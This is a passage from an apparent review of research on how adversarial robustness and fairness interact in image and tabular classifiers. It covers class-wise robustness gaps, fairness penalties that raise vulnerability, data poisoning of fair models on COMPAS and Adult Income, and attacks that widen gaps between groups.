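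It is also unclear whether the hard classes in real pictures are hard because they are spread out. Cats may be hard mainly because they resemble dogs, which a two-class model can't represent. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022) offer some evidence in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in very small steps and counted how many it took to change the answer. Classes that needed fewer steps had lower robust accuracy, but the two measures are nearly the same. The more informative finding is that attacked pictures drifted towards particular classes instead of scattering evenly over the wrong answers, and those classes tended to have poor robust accuracy. This is consistent with a few classes sharing a region where the network confuses them, though a correlation across ten classes can't establish that the drift causes the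 disparity.

### Larger training budgets

If robust training favours easy classes, stronger robust training might favour them more. Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 4/255 to 16/255 and tested them all at the same budget. These are the robust accuracies of a ResNet50 network under a one-step attack with a budget of 16/255:

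| Training budget | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average of all ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

Cats and deer became less robust in absolute terms while the average improved by 12 points. By contrast, when Xu and colleagues compared adversarial training with ordinary training, they found that every class gained some robustness. A company that raised its training budget because average robust accuracy kept rising would make its weakest classes easier to attack.

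Ma, Wang and Liu measure disparity by the variance of robust accuracy across classes. For this network, the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, rose from about 11 to 20 percentage points. The variance also rose with the training budget in two other networks and under stronger attacks.

The stronger attacks make the results harder to interpret. Under 20 steps of PGD, the ResNet50 trained at 4/255 averaged only 3.3% robust accuracy, so the classes could not differ much. Training at 16/255 raised the average to 23.9% and the standard deviation from roughly 3 to 12 points. Inequality therefore fell relative to the average, much as it did among the higher-scoring models in *GF-Score*. The fall in robust accuracy for cats and deer is better evidence of harm than the variance, but those figures come from the one-step attack, which overstates robust accuracy. The network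 trained at 16/255 scored 41.3% under that attack, compared with 23.9% under PGD.

Training can also put more weight on robustness without changing the budget. Xu and colleagues tried two settings of the TRADES trade-off parameter on CIFAR-10. The setting that gave robustness more weight cut average robust error from 57.7% to 49.3%, and the worst class's robust error fell almost as much, from 84.7% to 77.6%. But clean error rose by 5.0 points on average and by 7.9 points for the worst class. So more emphasis on robustness can make the weakest class less accurate on ordinary pictures without making it easier to attack.

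Ma, Wang and Liu also prove that, for a linear classifier and bell-curve data, the variance in robust accuracy rises with the training budget if the spreads of the two classes meet a stated condition. The three-threshold example is consistent with this: the gap in robust error between the classes is about 24 points at the most accurate threshold and about 32 at the most robust one. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, found errors in the proof of another theorem in Ma, Wang and Liu's paper. The proof has an inequality that fails when the budgets are small and an unexplained gap between two equations. The experiments don't depend on that proof.

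### When one class is rarer

Hu and colleagues consider a different reason for unequal performance. Their two classes have equally spread-out scores, but one class is $R$ times as common as the other. This is closer to many decisions about people. For example, far more borrowers repay than default, and most patients who take a screening test don't have the disease.

Take two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 whose centres are a distance $D$ apart, and measure the threshold from the midpoint between them. The most accurate threshold is

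$$t = \frac{\ln R}{D},$$

on the side of the rarer class. An attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon$ brings the centres closer together by $2\varepsilon$, so the most robust threshold is $\ln R/(D - 2\varepsilon)$, which is further from the midpoint. Intuitively, the attacker makes each score weaker evidence, so the classifier relies more on how common each class is.

Suppose the centres are at −1 and +1, the "−" class is three times as common and $\varepsilon$ is 0.25. The threshold moves from 0.55 to 0.73. Clean error rises from 32.6% to 39.5% for the rare class and falls from 6.1% to 4.2% for the common class, so the gap grows from 26.5 to 35.3 percentage points. If both classes were equally common, $\ln R$ would be 0, both thresholds would be at the midpoint and there would be no gap.

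Hu and colleagues prove this for normally distributed data in any number of dimensions and for a wide range of norms. They distinguish two effects. A robust classifier gives some features less weight, which usually lowers accuracy on both classes alike. It also separates the classes less clearly, which helps the common class and harms the rare one when the data are imbalanced.

In one example, each item has four strong features, which average +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, and 48 weak features, which average +0.5 and −0.5. The negative class is about 7.4 times as common as the positive class. An ordinary classifier that uses all 52 features misclassifies fewer than 0.1% of items in either class. An attacker with a budget of 0.75 can reverse the weak features, so the most robust classifier ignores them and misclassifies half of the positive class on clean data.

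The example is valid but extreme. The best robust classifier has an average robust error of about 11.7%, while one that always predicted the common class would score 11.9%. The budget is so large that a classifier can learn nothing robust about the rare class. A developer who checked the robust error of each class would probably conclude that the budget was wrong for the task. Overall robust error would not reveal this, because the common class dominates the average.

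The result also depends on the shape of the curves. Bell curves have thin tails, so extreme scores are very rare. Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are much heavier, and found that robustness can leave the gap unchanged or shrink it.

For example, suppose two Cauchy curves are centred on −5 and +5, the "−" class is three times as common and $\varepsilon$ is 1. The most accurate threshold is about 1.40 and the most robust one is about 1.14, which is closer to the midpoint. Moving from the first to the second lowers clean error for the rare class from 8.6% to 8.1% and raises it for the common class from 4.9% to 5.1%. With these tails, the threshold sits at a roughly fixed fraction of the distance between the centres, so it moves inwards when the attacker brings the centres closer together, whereas with bell curves it moves outwards. If the imbalance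 is extreme enough, both the ordinary and the robust classifier label everything as the common class, so the gap between the classes is the same for both.

Their experiments partly match the theory. They trained classifiers with imbalance ratios of 1, 2, 5 and 10, averaging over five runs. On simulated bell-curve data and the handwritten digits of MNIST, adversarial training widened the gap in clean accuracy whenever one class was rarer, and more so as the imbalance grew. On cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, it added almost nothing to the gap at ratios of 5 and 10, where even the ordinary classifier hardly ever recognized the rarer class. Hu and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 behaves like heavy-tailed data, and they found its distribution more scattered than that of MNIST. Their further experiments made it unlikely that too little training was the cause.

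The two theories are complementary. Robust training can favour a class because its examples are tightly grouped or because it has more of them. A common but varied class might gain from its size and lose from its spread. Cresswell adds a third cause, bias that a network picks up in pretraining, before adversarial training starts.

### From classes to protected groups

The mechanism that widens gaps between classes need not widen gaps between groups of people.

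To see why, let the "+" class from the three-threshold example be applicants who would repay a loan and the "−" class be applicants who would default, with a lender that approves anyone above the threshold. The lender serves two groups of equal size. In group A, 60% of applicants would repay, and in group B, 40% would. Assume that people with the same outcome have the same spread of scores whichever group they belong to. Moving from the most accurate to the most robust threshold then has these effects on clean data:

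| Gap, in percentage points | Threshold 0.24 | Threshold 0.44 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, repayers minus defaulters | 24.4 | 31.4 |
| Demographic parity difference | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0 | 0 |
| Error rate, group A minus group B | 4.9 | 6.3 |

The gap between the classes grows by 7 points, but the demographic parity difference barely changes. The robust lender is stricter with everyone. It rejects more people who would repay, but in the same proportion in both groups, so the equal opportunity difference stays at zero. Accuracy parity gets slightly worse because the lender now makes more mistakes about repayers, and group A has more of them.

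This result depends on the assumption that the groups differ only in their outcomes. If creditworthy applicants in group B tended to score just above the old threshold, while those in group A scored well above it, the stricter lender would reject more of group B's creditworthy applicants. Class-wise disparity can therefore become discrimination, but whether it does depends on where each group's members lie relative to the threshold, which has to be determined from data.

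Some of that data comes from the Adult Income benchmark. *Adversarial Training Negatively Affects Fairness* (Sooksatra and Rivas, 2021) tested whether adversarial training changed the fairness of models trained on it. Rivas and Frank summarize the result as showing that adversarial training can increase a measure of unfairness based on equalized odds and widen disparities between classes. In the abstract of a later keynote talk, Rivas described adversarial training more broadly as harmful to several fairness measures.

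Newer work by Rivas and Frank on the same benchmark found less uniform effects. PGD training without a fairness constraint barely changed the demographic parity difference between men and women on clean data, which went from 18.95 to 18.48 points for logistic regression and from 18.64 to 18.30 for a small neural network. The equal opportunity difference rose from 12.2 to 17.3 points for logistic regression, but only from 8.0 to 8.7 for the network. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the equal opportunity differences varied by four to five points between runs, so the increase for logistic regression is suggestive and the one for the network could easily be chance. Under attack, adversarial training reduced the parity difference for logistic regression from 23.9 to 19.2 points.

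These results closely resemble the lender's. Demographic parity was stable, but a measure calculated only among people with the same outcome could have worsened. The training was also fairly mild, because the attack was weaker than its nominal budget, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest that the side effects grow with the budget.

In other tabular experiments, *Fast & Fair* (2024) found that robust training could worsen fairness at a very small budget but improve it at larger ones. In one case, at a budget of 0.18, every fairness gap on the training data was smaller than with ordinary training, but test accuracy fell from around 78% to 73%.

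The smaller gaps at a budget of 0.18 may be a step towards a model that ignores its input. When the budget increased to 0.2, the classifier eventually stopped giving anyone the positive answer, which closes the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps without helping anyone. To check whether that was happening at 0.18, a tester would need to know whether the worse-off group's true-positive rate had risen or the other group's had fallen to meet it. *Fast & Fair* warns that its results may not carry over to other datasets.

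The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) reports a study in which certified defences, which come with a proof that small changes to the input can't alter the answer, improved fairness. Combining them with a method for reducing bias improved both robustness and fairness. This is a reason to doubt that robust training must harm protected groups, but the survey describes the finding in only two sentences, and it is again unclear whether any group was actually better off.

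Class-wise disparity would carry over most directly to face identification, where every enrolled person is a separate class. If the people who are hard to recognize belong disproportionately to one ethnic group, a gap between classes is also a gap between groups. Xu and colleagues suggest that a robustly trained system might protect some communities better than others, though their experiments used only pictures of animals, vehicles and house numbers. If the pattern seen on CIFAR-10 also holds for faces, adversarial training would bring the smallest gain in robustness and the largest rise in errors on unaltered images for the people whom ordinary networks already recognize least accurately.

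## Does enforcing fairness make a model easier to attack?

Tran and colleagues studied the reverse of the effect that Xu and colleagues found, asking whether training a model to make similar numbers of mistakes in every group makes its inputs easier to attack. They prove that it does in a simple setting, and their experiments on photographs suggest the same. A fairness constraint can also help an attacker who tampers with the training data, but for a different reason.

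### A penalty on unequal losses

Tran and colleagues define fairness as accuracy parity. To train for it, they add a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\min_\theta \; L(D) + \lambda \sum_{a} \big| L(D_a) - L(D) \big|,$$

where $L(D)$ is the average loss on all the training data, $L(D_a)$ is the average loss on group $a$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose two groups of equal size have average losses of 0.2 and 0.6. The overall loss is 0.4 and each group is 0.2 away from it, so with $\lambda = 1$ the total is 0.8. A model with a loss of 0.5 in both groups has a total of only 0.5. Training therefore prefers the second model, although it is worse on average and much worse for the first group.

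The theory uses the same kind of data as the three-threshold example, with one compact class and one that is $K$ times as spread out, and treats the two classes as the two groups. If the classes are centred on $\mu_-$ and $\mu_+$, both have the same clean error at

$$\theta_{\text{fair}} = \mu_- + \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{K+1}.$$

This point is the same number of standard deviations from both centres. Tran and colleagues prove that, as long as $K$ and the perturbation budget are not too large,

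$$\theta_{\text{fair}} \le \theta_{\text{accurate}} \le \theta_{\text{robust}}.$$

In the three-threshold example, these are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.44, so the fair threshold is the closest to the centre of the compact class. With a budget of 0.25, boundary error is 6.4% at the fair threshold and 5.1% at the most accurate one. A weak penalty moves the threshold part of the way towards the fair threshold. Once the errors are equal, a larger $\lambda$ has no effect.

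Tran and colleagues explain the result by the distance between the inputs and the threshold. They prove that the fair threshold has the smallest average distance to the inputs of any threshold between the two centres. In the example, the average distance is 1.45 at the fair threshold, 1.53 at the most accurate one and 1.58 at the most robust one. But inputs on the wrong side of the boundary account for exactly half of the fall from 1.53 to 1.45 in this setting. Those inputs already count as errors, so boundary error better measures the harm the penalty does.

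### Faces and CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested whether the effect occurs in neural networks by training three kinds of network on UTKFace, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The UTKFace tasks included predicting which of five ethnic categories a person belonged to and predicting their age band. As the fairness penalty grew, clean errors generally rose, the differences in error between groups shrank, and the average distance to the decision boundary fell sharply. A different fairness method, which gives extra weight to the groups with the highest losses, produced a similar pattern.

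The most direct evidence comes from attacks. In the ethnicity task, the VGG-13 network had boundary errors "up to 9% larger" with the fairness penalty than without it. This could mean 9 percentage points or 9% of the original figure. If the boundary error were 20% without the penalty, it would be up to 29% with the penalty on the first reading and up to 21.8% on the second.

The distance results are weaker evidence because Tran and colleagues used the gap between the network's two highest output probabilities as a stand-in for distance to the decision boundary. Like *GF-Score*, that gap measures confidence, which a penalty could lower without moving the boundary.

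The main experiments use RFGSM, which takes a random step and then a single gradient step, so it is a weaker attack than PGD. With a strong enough attack, the difference between fair and ordinary networks would disappear. Xu and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network already had a robust error of 100% under PGD at the usual budget, which no fairness penalty could raise. The extra vulnerability from enforcing fairness matters mainly if the attacker is weak, or if the developer has also trained the network to resist attacks.

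Tran and colleagues tested this second case by combining PGD adversarial training with the penalty. In the conference version of their paper, *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024), the training loss is the sum of the clean loss, the loss on attacked images and the fairness penalty. On the UTKFace ethnicity task, a larger training budget lowered robust error at every penalty strength they tried, so adversarial training still works on a model trained for fairness, but it also raised clean error considerably. In the 2022 version, a stronger penalty also reduced these networks' average distance to the boundary.

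The results suggest that Xu and colleagues' remedy, which penalizes gaps in both clean and robust error, may not ease the conflict between fairness and robustness much. This evidence is limited because the experiment's penalty compares the groups only on clean images.

### Why the ramp loss helps

Part of the damage comes from how networks learn. An error count has no useful gradient, so developers train on a smoother loss, and the common ones grow without limit as an input lies further on the wrong side of the boundary. Tran and colleagues replace them with the ramp loss, which never exceeds 1:

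$$\ell_{\text{ramp}} = \min\big(1, \max(0,\, 1 - Y f(X))\big).$$

Here $Y$ is the correct answer, written as +1 or −1, and $f(X)$ is the model's score. Their product is positive when the model is right.

| $Y f(X)$ | Log loss | Exponential loss | Ramp loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right, far from the boundary) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.5 (right, close) | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 (wrong, close) | 0.97 | 1.65 | 1 |
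| −5 (wrong, far) | 5.01 | 148.41 | 1 |

Suppose a model misclassifies 10 of 100 people in each of two groups, so it satisfies accuracy parity. Each mistake has a product of −0.5 in group A and −5 in group B. With the log loss, these mistakes add 0.10 to group A's average loss and 0.50 to group B's. This gap triggers the fairness penalty, and training moves the boundary further towards group A's inputs than equal error rates require. With the ramp loss, the mistakes add 0.10 in both groups, so there is no gap to correct.

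In the UTKFace ethnicity task, fair networks trained with the ramp loss had lower clean and boundary errors than those trained with the standard loss. Tran and colleagues report that the ramp-loss networks were both fairer and more robust in the large majority of the settings they tried.

The ramp loss can't remove the conflict entirely, because the theorem already uses error counts. Even a method that equalized error counts perfectly would choose −0.33 in the example. Another drawback is that the ramp loss has zero gradient for every misclassified input, so the people the model gets wrong have no direct influence on the next update. If most of them belong to one group, training may do little for that group. A developer who uses the ramp loss should check the error rates directly, since similar ramp losses don't guarantee similar error rates.

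### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the groups are equally large, that each group has a single correct answer, that the classifier is a linear threshold and that fairness means accuracy parity. Group size makes a large difference because the most accurate threshold shifts to favour the more common class, while the fair threshold in the example stays at −0.33.

| Which class is more common | Most accurate threshold | Boundary error there | Boundary error at the fair threshold |
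|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out class, 2 to 1 | −0.33 | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Neither | 0.24 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Compact class, 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 3.7% | 7.1% |

If the spread-out class is twice as common, the most accurate classifier already has equal errors, so enforcing fairness doesn't reduce robustness. If the compact class is twice as common, enforcing fairness nearly doubles the boundary error. A developer therefore can't use the theorem to estimate the loss of robustness without looking at the data.

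The assumption that each group has a single correct answer also holds in the experiments. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST the groups are the classes, and on UTKFace the network predicts the same ethnic category or age band that defines the groups. The evidence is therefore about disparity between classes, even when the classes are ethnic categories.

The conclusion can still hold when each group contains both repayers and defaulters. Suppose that 60% of applicants in one of the earlier lender's groups would repay, and 40% in the other. Because these shares differ, the groups' error rates match only if the lender misjudges the same proportion of repayers as of defaulters, which again happens at a threshold of −0.33. But if one group has the higher error rate because many of its defaulters score just above 0.24, the lender could narrow the gap by raising the threshold, which would also move it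 towards the most robust setting.

The choice of fairness measure can reverse the result. In the lender's case, equal opportunity holds at every threshold, so enforcing it changes nothing. Demographic parity holds only at a threshold of −3, where the lender approves 97.7% of each group. Few applicants score near −3, so boundary error there is only 0.9%. Enforcing demographic parity therefore makes the model harder to attack, but also nearly useless, because half of its decisions are wrong.

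The linear threshold is the assumption that matters most for claims about neural networks. A threshold can help one class only by moving towards the other, whereas a network can bend its boundary or learn better features for the group on which it performs badly. Nanda and colleagues' toy example had two equally accurate boundaries, one of which left the groups equally exposed to attack. The shape of the data also matters. In Hu and colleagues' example with heavy-tailed curves, the equal-error threshold is the midpoint, and the most robust threshold lies between it and the most accurate one. A mild fairness penalty would therefore move the threshold from the most accurate position towards the most robust one.

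A defensible conclusion is that a standard penalty on group losses often makes image networks somewhat easier to attack, and that developers should measure the effect each time they use one. Tran and colleagues call the conflict between fairness and robustness "unavoidable", but that is too strong for anything beyond their simple setting.

### Attackers who choose the training data

Many developers enforce fairness on the training data and hope it carries over to new cases. An attacker who can influence that data can exploit the fairness constraint. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, tested this on logistic regression models trained to satisfy equalized odds. They limited the fairness gap, defined as the larger of the differences between groups in false-positive and false-negative rates.

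The attacker can add records to the training set but cannot invent applicants. In the weaker attack, the attacker only selects genuine records from a pool, as a biased official might by passing on some files and leaving out others. In the stronger attack, the attacker can also reverse the records' labels. The attacker chooses the records one at a time.

1. For each record in the pool, calculate the current model's loss on it, and the fairness gap that would result if the attacker added many copies of it.
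2. Add the record with the highest weighted sum of the two.
3. Update the model as if it had trained on the chosen record, and repeat.

The table shows test accuracy on COMPAS, with race as the protected attribute, when the attacker added records equal to 10% of the clean training data. Each figure is the lowest accuracy that any of the paper's main attacks caused.

| Limit on the fairness gap in training | No attack | Attacker selects records | Attacker can also reverse labels |
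|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.1 | 94.0% | 80.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.01 | 93.5% | 73.1% | 71.0% |
| 0 (exact) | 87.4% | 70.8% | 68.3% |

Limiting the gap to 0.01 barely lowered accuracy without an attack, but it increased the damage from selected records from 6 points to 20. Chang and colleagues tried more attacks on the constrained models than on the unconstrained one, but that does not fully explain the difference, because the one attack they used on all four models also harmed the constrained ones more, leaving them with accuracies of 81.5%, 78.0% and 70.8%.

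The attacks also reduced fairness. On test data, selected records raised the fairness gap from 0.06 to 0.37 for the model with a limit of 0.01, and from 0.21 to 0.26 for the unconstrained model. The developer would see the constrained model meet its fairness target in training, but it would treat new people less equally than the model trained without a target.

### Why a small group gives leverage

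The clean COMPAS training set had about 2,111 records, and only 7.2% of them, or about 152, were Black defendants with a positive label. The attacker added about 211 records, mostly of that kind. If all 211 were, the attacker would control 58% of the subgroup while supplying only 9% of the whole training set. In general, an attacker who adds records equal to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean data to a subgroup with a share $p$ of it controls

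$$\frac{\varepsilon}{p + \varepsilon}$$

of that subgroup. For white defendants with a positive label, who made up 31.8% of the data, the same attack would give control of only 24%.

An ordinary model can misclassify the few hundred added records, and its accuracy on them was close to zero. If a model constrained to equalized odds did the same while classifying all the genuine records correctly, its error rate would be 58% on Black defendants with a positive label and 0% on white defendants with one, which the constraint doesn't allow. To close the gap, training must either fit the added records, which distorts the model for everyone, or introduce errors on white defendants. Chang and colleagues found that their attack lowered accuracy more for the white majority than for the minority in the constrained models, but more for the minority in the unconstrained model.

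These effects are probably large partly because of how Chang and colleagues prepared the data. Logistic regression is only 66.6% accurate on the full COMPAS data, which makes the effect of an attack hard to see. They therefore removed the 40% of records that were hardest to classify and put them in the attacker's pool, where they made up 2,112 of the 2,639 records. This gave the attacker many records that contradicted the clean data. Even records drawn at random from this pool cut the accuracy of the model with a limit of 0.01 from 93.5% to 89.2%, without harming the unconstrained model.

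On Adult Income, where the researchers removed only 10% of records, selecting records lowered the same model's accuracy by about 2 points, from 93.8% to 91.7%. Reversing labels as well lowered it to 80.9%, about what a model would score by giving everyone the same answer. The pool held too few high-income women to supply the full attack. The effect goes in the same direction in both datasets, but the COMPAS figures are better read as a warning than as an estimate of the damage a real attacker would do.

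### The limits of learning fairly from bad data

Better algorithms might be expected to solve the problem, but Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, show that no algorithm can do so in every case. Their attacker replaces a random fraction $\alpha$ of the training records with anything at all, knowing the learning algorithm and the rest of the data. They construct cases in which, at least half the time, any algorithm returns a classifier whose demographic parity difference exceeds that of the best available one by at least

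$$\frac{\alpha}{2 P_0 P_1 (1-\alpha)},$$

up to a maximum of 1, where $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the population shares of the two groups. If the attacker controls 1% of the records, the excess is about 2 percentage points for groups of equal size, 6 points if the smaller group is 10% of the population, and 26 points if it is 2%. Collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker controls the same fraction of it.

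The proof uses two possible worlds that differ only in two rare kinds of person. In one world, people of the first kind belong to group A and should be rejected, and in the other they belong to group B and should be approved. The second kind is the reverse. The attacker adds records that would be genuine in the other world until the training data look identical in both. A different classifier is fair and accurate in each world, so an algorithm that has only the data must sometimes choose the wrong one.

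In a related construction, the classifier is as accurate as possible but still unfair, so a company that monitored only accuracy would not notice the unfairness. Konstantinov and Lampert also show that relatively simple algorithms keep the excess unfairness within a constant factor of this limit. However, the impossible cases use a deliberately restricted set of classifiers, which excludes models that give everyone the same answer.

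A developer can reduce the cost in accuracy by letting the model make some decisions at random, according to Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*. Their classifier uses group membership and, for a chosen fraction of people in each group, replaces its normal answer with a weighted coin toss. The classifier must satisfy the fairness constraint on the corrupted data, and the question is how much accuracy it loses on clean data. With unlimited data, the worst-case loss depends on the constraint:

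| Constraint | Worst-case loss of accuracy | With 1% of records corrupted, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| None | proportional to $\alpha$ | 1 point |
| Demographic parity | proportional to $\alpha$ | 1 point |
| Equal opportunity | proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha}$ | 10 points |
| Equalized odds | does not shrink with $\alpha$ | can be large |

Enforcing demographic parity on data that an attacker has altered reduces overall accuracy only slightly, because a small group is easy to distort but contains few people. An attacker who controls 1% of the records can shift the apparent approval rate of a group with 10% of the population by up to about 9 points. The developer can offset that by deciding at random for roughly 9% of the group, which is about 1% of the population. Members of the small group bear the resulting loss in accuracy.

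Suppose a model must satisfy equalized odds, one group supplies 1% of the records, and an attacker controls another 1%. The attacker can copy every record in the group and give each copy the opposite label. In the corrupted data, people in the group who deserve approval look the same as those who don't, so every classifier has equal true-positive and false-positive rates for them. The constraint forces the same equality on everyone else, and the model can do no better than ignore its inputs. This fits the results of Chang and colleagues, who also used equalized odds and found that the damage grew as they tightened the constraint.

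A fairness constraint can sometimes correct for bad data. Chang and colleagues cite a proof that if records from one group are under-represented or wrongly labelled according to a simple random pattern, training with an equal opportunity constraint can recover the most accurate classifier for the true population. This works because the errors follow a pattern that the constraint corrects. An attacker who knows the constraint can instead choose records that defeat it. The number of records the attacker needs depends largely on how many verified records there are in the smallest combination of group and label.

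## Can small changes make a fair model unfair?

Fairness scores depend on a model's decisions, so they can change when the decisions do. If many people lie close to the decision boundary, small changes to their data can reverse enough decisions to turn a narrow gap between groups into a wide one. Chang and colleagues' attackers mainly wanted to lower accuracy, and the fairness constraint made this easier. Other attackers try to widen the gap, either by altering the inputs to a trained model or by tampering with its training data.

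### Attacking the gap

In Chai and Wang's version of PGD, the difference between two groups' average scores takes the place of the loss:

$$L = \left| \frac{1}{N_A}\sum_{i \in A} f(x_i) - \frac{1}{N_B}\sum_{i \in B} f(x_i) \right|,$$

where $f(x)$, between 0 and 1, is the model's score for the favourable decision, and $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the sizes of the groups. Group A is the advantaged group, meaning the one with the higher average score.

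Changing one person's data affects only that person's term in the formula for the difference between the groups' average scores. The difference grows when a score in group A rises or a score in group B falls, so the attacker pushes every score in group A up and every score in group B down. Group sizes don't matter because projected gradient descent (PGD) uses only the sign of the gradient. The attacker needs the model's gradient and each person's group, but not the correct answers.

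Suppose a lender approves anyone with a score of at least 0, and the scores in both groups are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The lender approves half of each group. An attacker who can move each score by 0.2 can raise approvals to 60% in group A and cut them to 40% in group B, so the parity difference goes from 0 to 20 points. A second lender whose scores are spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2 would look equally fair on clean data, but the same attack would produce a difference of 100 points.

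Chai and Wang's CelebA model, which classified people in photographs by gender, is close to the second case because its gap between young and old people grew from 0.03 to 0.86. If they scaled colour values from 0 to 1, their budget of 0.1 is about three times the 8/255 usually used for CIFAR-10, so the result doesn't show what the smaller change would do.

Few attackers could carry out the whole attack. Applicants in group B have no reason to lower their own scores, so the attacker would need to control the data before it reaches the model, as a data supplier might. But applicants in group A could raise their own scores by misreporting their finances, and in the lender's case this alone would create a difference of 10 points.

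### Where the two attacks push the same way

Chai and Wang sort people into eight categories by their group, the correct answer and whether the model gets it right. The table applies these categories to the bank from the opening section, which approved 58 of 100 applicants in group A and 22 of 100 in group B.

| Applicants | Number | Attack on accuracy | Attack on fairness | What the fairness attack can do |
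|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay, approved | 54 | Lowers score | Raises score | Nothing |
| A, would repay, rejected | 6 | Lowers score | Raises score | Correct a mistake |
| A, would default, approved | 4 | Raises score | Raises score | Nothing |
| A, would default, rejected | 36 | Raises score | Raises score | Cause a wrong approval |
| B, would repay, approved | 16 | Lowers score | Lowers score | Cause a wrong rejection |
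| B, would repay, rejected | 4 | Lowers score | Lowers score | Nothing |
| B, would default, approved | 6 | Raises score | Lowers score | Correct a mistake |
| B, would default, rejected | 74 | Raises score | Lowers score | Nothing |

The attacks push in the same direction for 60 of the 200 applicants, group A's defaulters and group B's repayers, and in opposite directions for the rest.

With a large enough budget, the fairness attack makes the bank approve everyone in group A and no one in group B. The parity difference rises from 36 to 100 points, but accuracy falls only from 90% to 70%, because the attack corrects 12 mistakes while causing 52. An unlimited attack on accuracy makes the bank approve everyone who would default and reject everyone who would repay. Accuracy is then 0%. The true-positive rate is 0% and the false-positive rate is 100% in both groups, so the bank satisfies equalized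 odds, but the parity difference is 40 points in favour of group B.

A tester who runs an ordinary PGD attack and then calculates equalized odds could conclude that a model is fair under attack when it misclassifies everyone. Testing fairness under attack requires an attack designed to widen the gap in error rates between groups.

Chai and Wang also prove that an attack that completely succeeds against demographic parity succeeds against equalized odds. The reverse isn't always true. Suppose 40% of group A would default on a loan and 20% of group B would repay. If an attack makes a bank approve only the defaulters in group A and only the repayers in group B, the bank's decisions violate equalized odds as much as possible, but the demographic parity difference is only 20 percentage points.

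### Does resistance to one attack bring resistance to the other?

Ordinary robustness limits how much damage a fairness attack can do. To widen the parity difference, the attacker must turn rejections into approvals in group A, or approvals into rejections in group B. Each reversal either spoils a correct decision, which counts towards that group's boundary error, or corrects a mistake, which counts towards its natural error. So

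$$\text{gap under attack} \le \text{clean gap} + R_{\text{rob}}(A) + R_{\text{rob}}(B).$$

If the bank's robust error were 15% in each group, an attacker could raise the parity difference from 36 to at most 66 points. If the robust error were 40%, the limit would exceed 100 points and be useless.

Resistance to a fairness attack gives less assurance about accuracy, because the attack never lowers group A's scores or raises group B's. For example, all of group A's approved applicants could score just above the boundary, and the attack would not reveal it.

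Chai and Wang deal with this by comparing similar people in different groups. For a correctly approved applicant in group B, both attacks lower the score. If a correctly approved applicant in group A has similar data, and the model responds similarly to small changes in both people's data, an accuracy attack should lower both scores by similar amounts. Their theorem is

$$F_A \le \min_{B}\Big[\xi_B + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sqrt{n}\,\alpha K d_t\Big].$$

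Here $F_A$ is how much an accuracy attack changes the score of the applicant in group A, and $\xi_B$ is how much a fairness attack changes the score of a correctly approved applicant in group B. The attack takes $T$ steps of size $\alpha$ on $n$ input features, and $d_t$ is the distance between the two applicants at step $t$. The minimum selects the applicant in group B who gives the tightest limit.

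The theorem assumes that the model's gradient is Lipschitz with constant $K$, meaning that the gradients at two inputs differ by at most $K$ times the distance between the inputs. Networks with the common ReLU activation don't satisfy this assumption, because their gradient jumps where two linear pieces meet.

Even when the assumption holds, the limit can be too loose to be useful. With 14 features, 20 steps of 0.02 and $K = 1$, two applicants who stay at a distance of 1 throughout the attack add about 1.5 to the limit, which rules nothing out because scores run from 0 to 1. At a distance of 0.1, they add 0.15. The theorem is therefore informative only when people in one group have close counterparts in the other, and the people an auditor is most worried about may not have them.

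Chai and Wang's theorem in the other direction covers applicants in group A who would repay but whom the model rejects. A fairness attack raises their scores, and an accuracy attack lowers them. The theorem bounds how much a fairness attack's effect on these applicants can differ from its effect on similar wrongly rejected applicants in group B. The bound is tighter when the group B applicants are stable under an accuracy attack. But the proof treats the model as linear at each step and drops the remainders, so the bound is approximate, and a tighter bound doesn't guarantee a smaller actual change.

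### Training on both

The theorems suggest a method that Chai and Wang call fair adversarial training. The developer trains the model on inputs altered by an ordinary accuracy attack and also applies a fairness method. Chai and Wang tried three: correcting the training labels, penalizing violations of equalized odds during training, and adjusting the decisions afterwards. The fairness method is meant to keep the clean gap small, and the adversarial training to stop an attack from widening it.

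The experiments used small neural networks, with race as the protected attribute on Adult Income and COMPAS, sex on German credit data, and age on CelebA. Networks trained without adversarial training became much less fair under attack, even if they had used one of the fairness methods. Adversarial training alone made the fairness gaps grow more slowly, and adding a fairness method reduced them further. Larger training budgets gave more protection. Training against the fairness attack also made a network more accurate under an ordinary attack.

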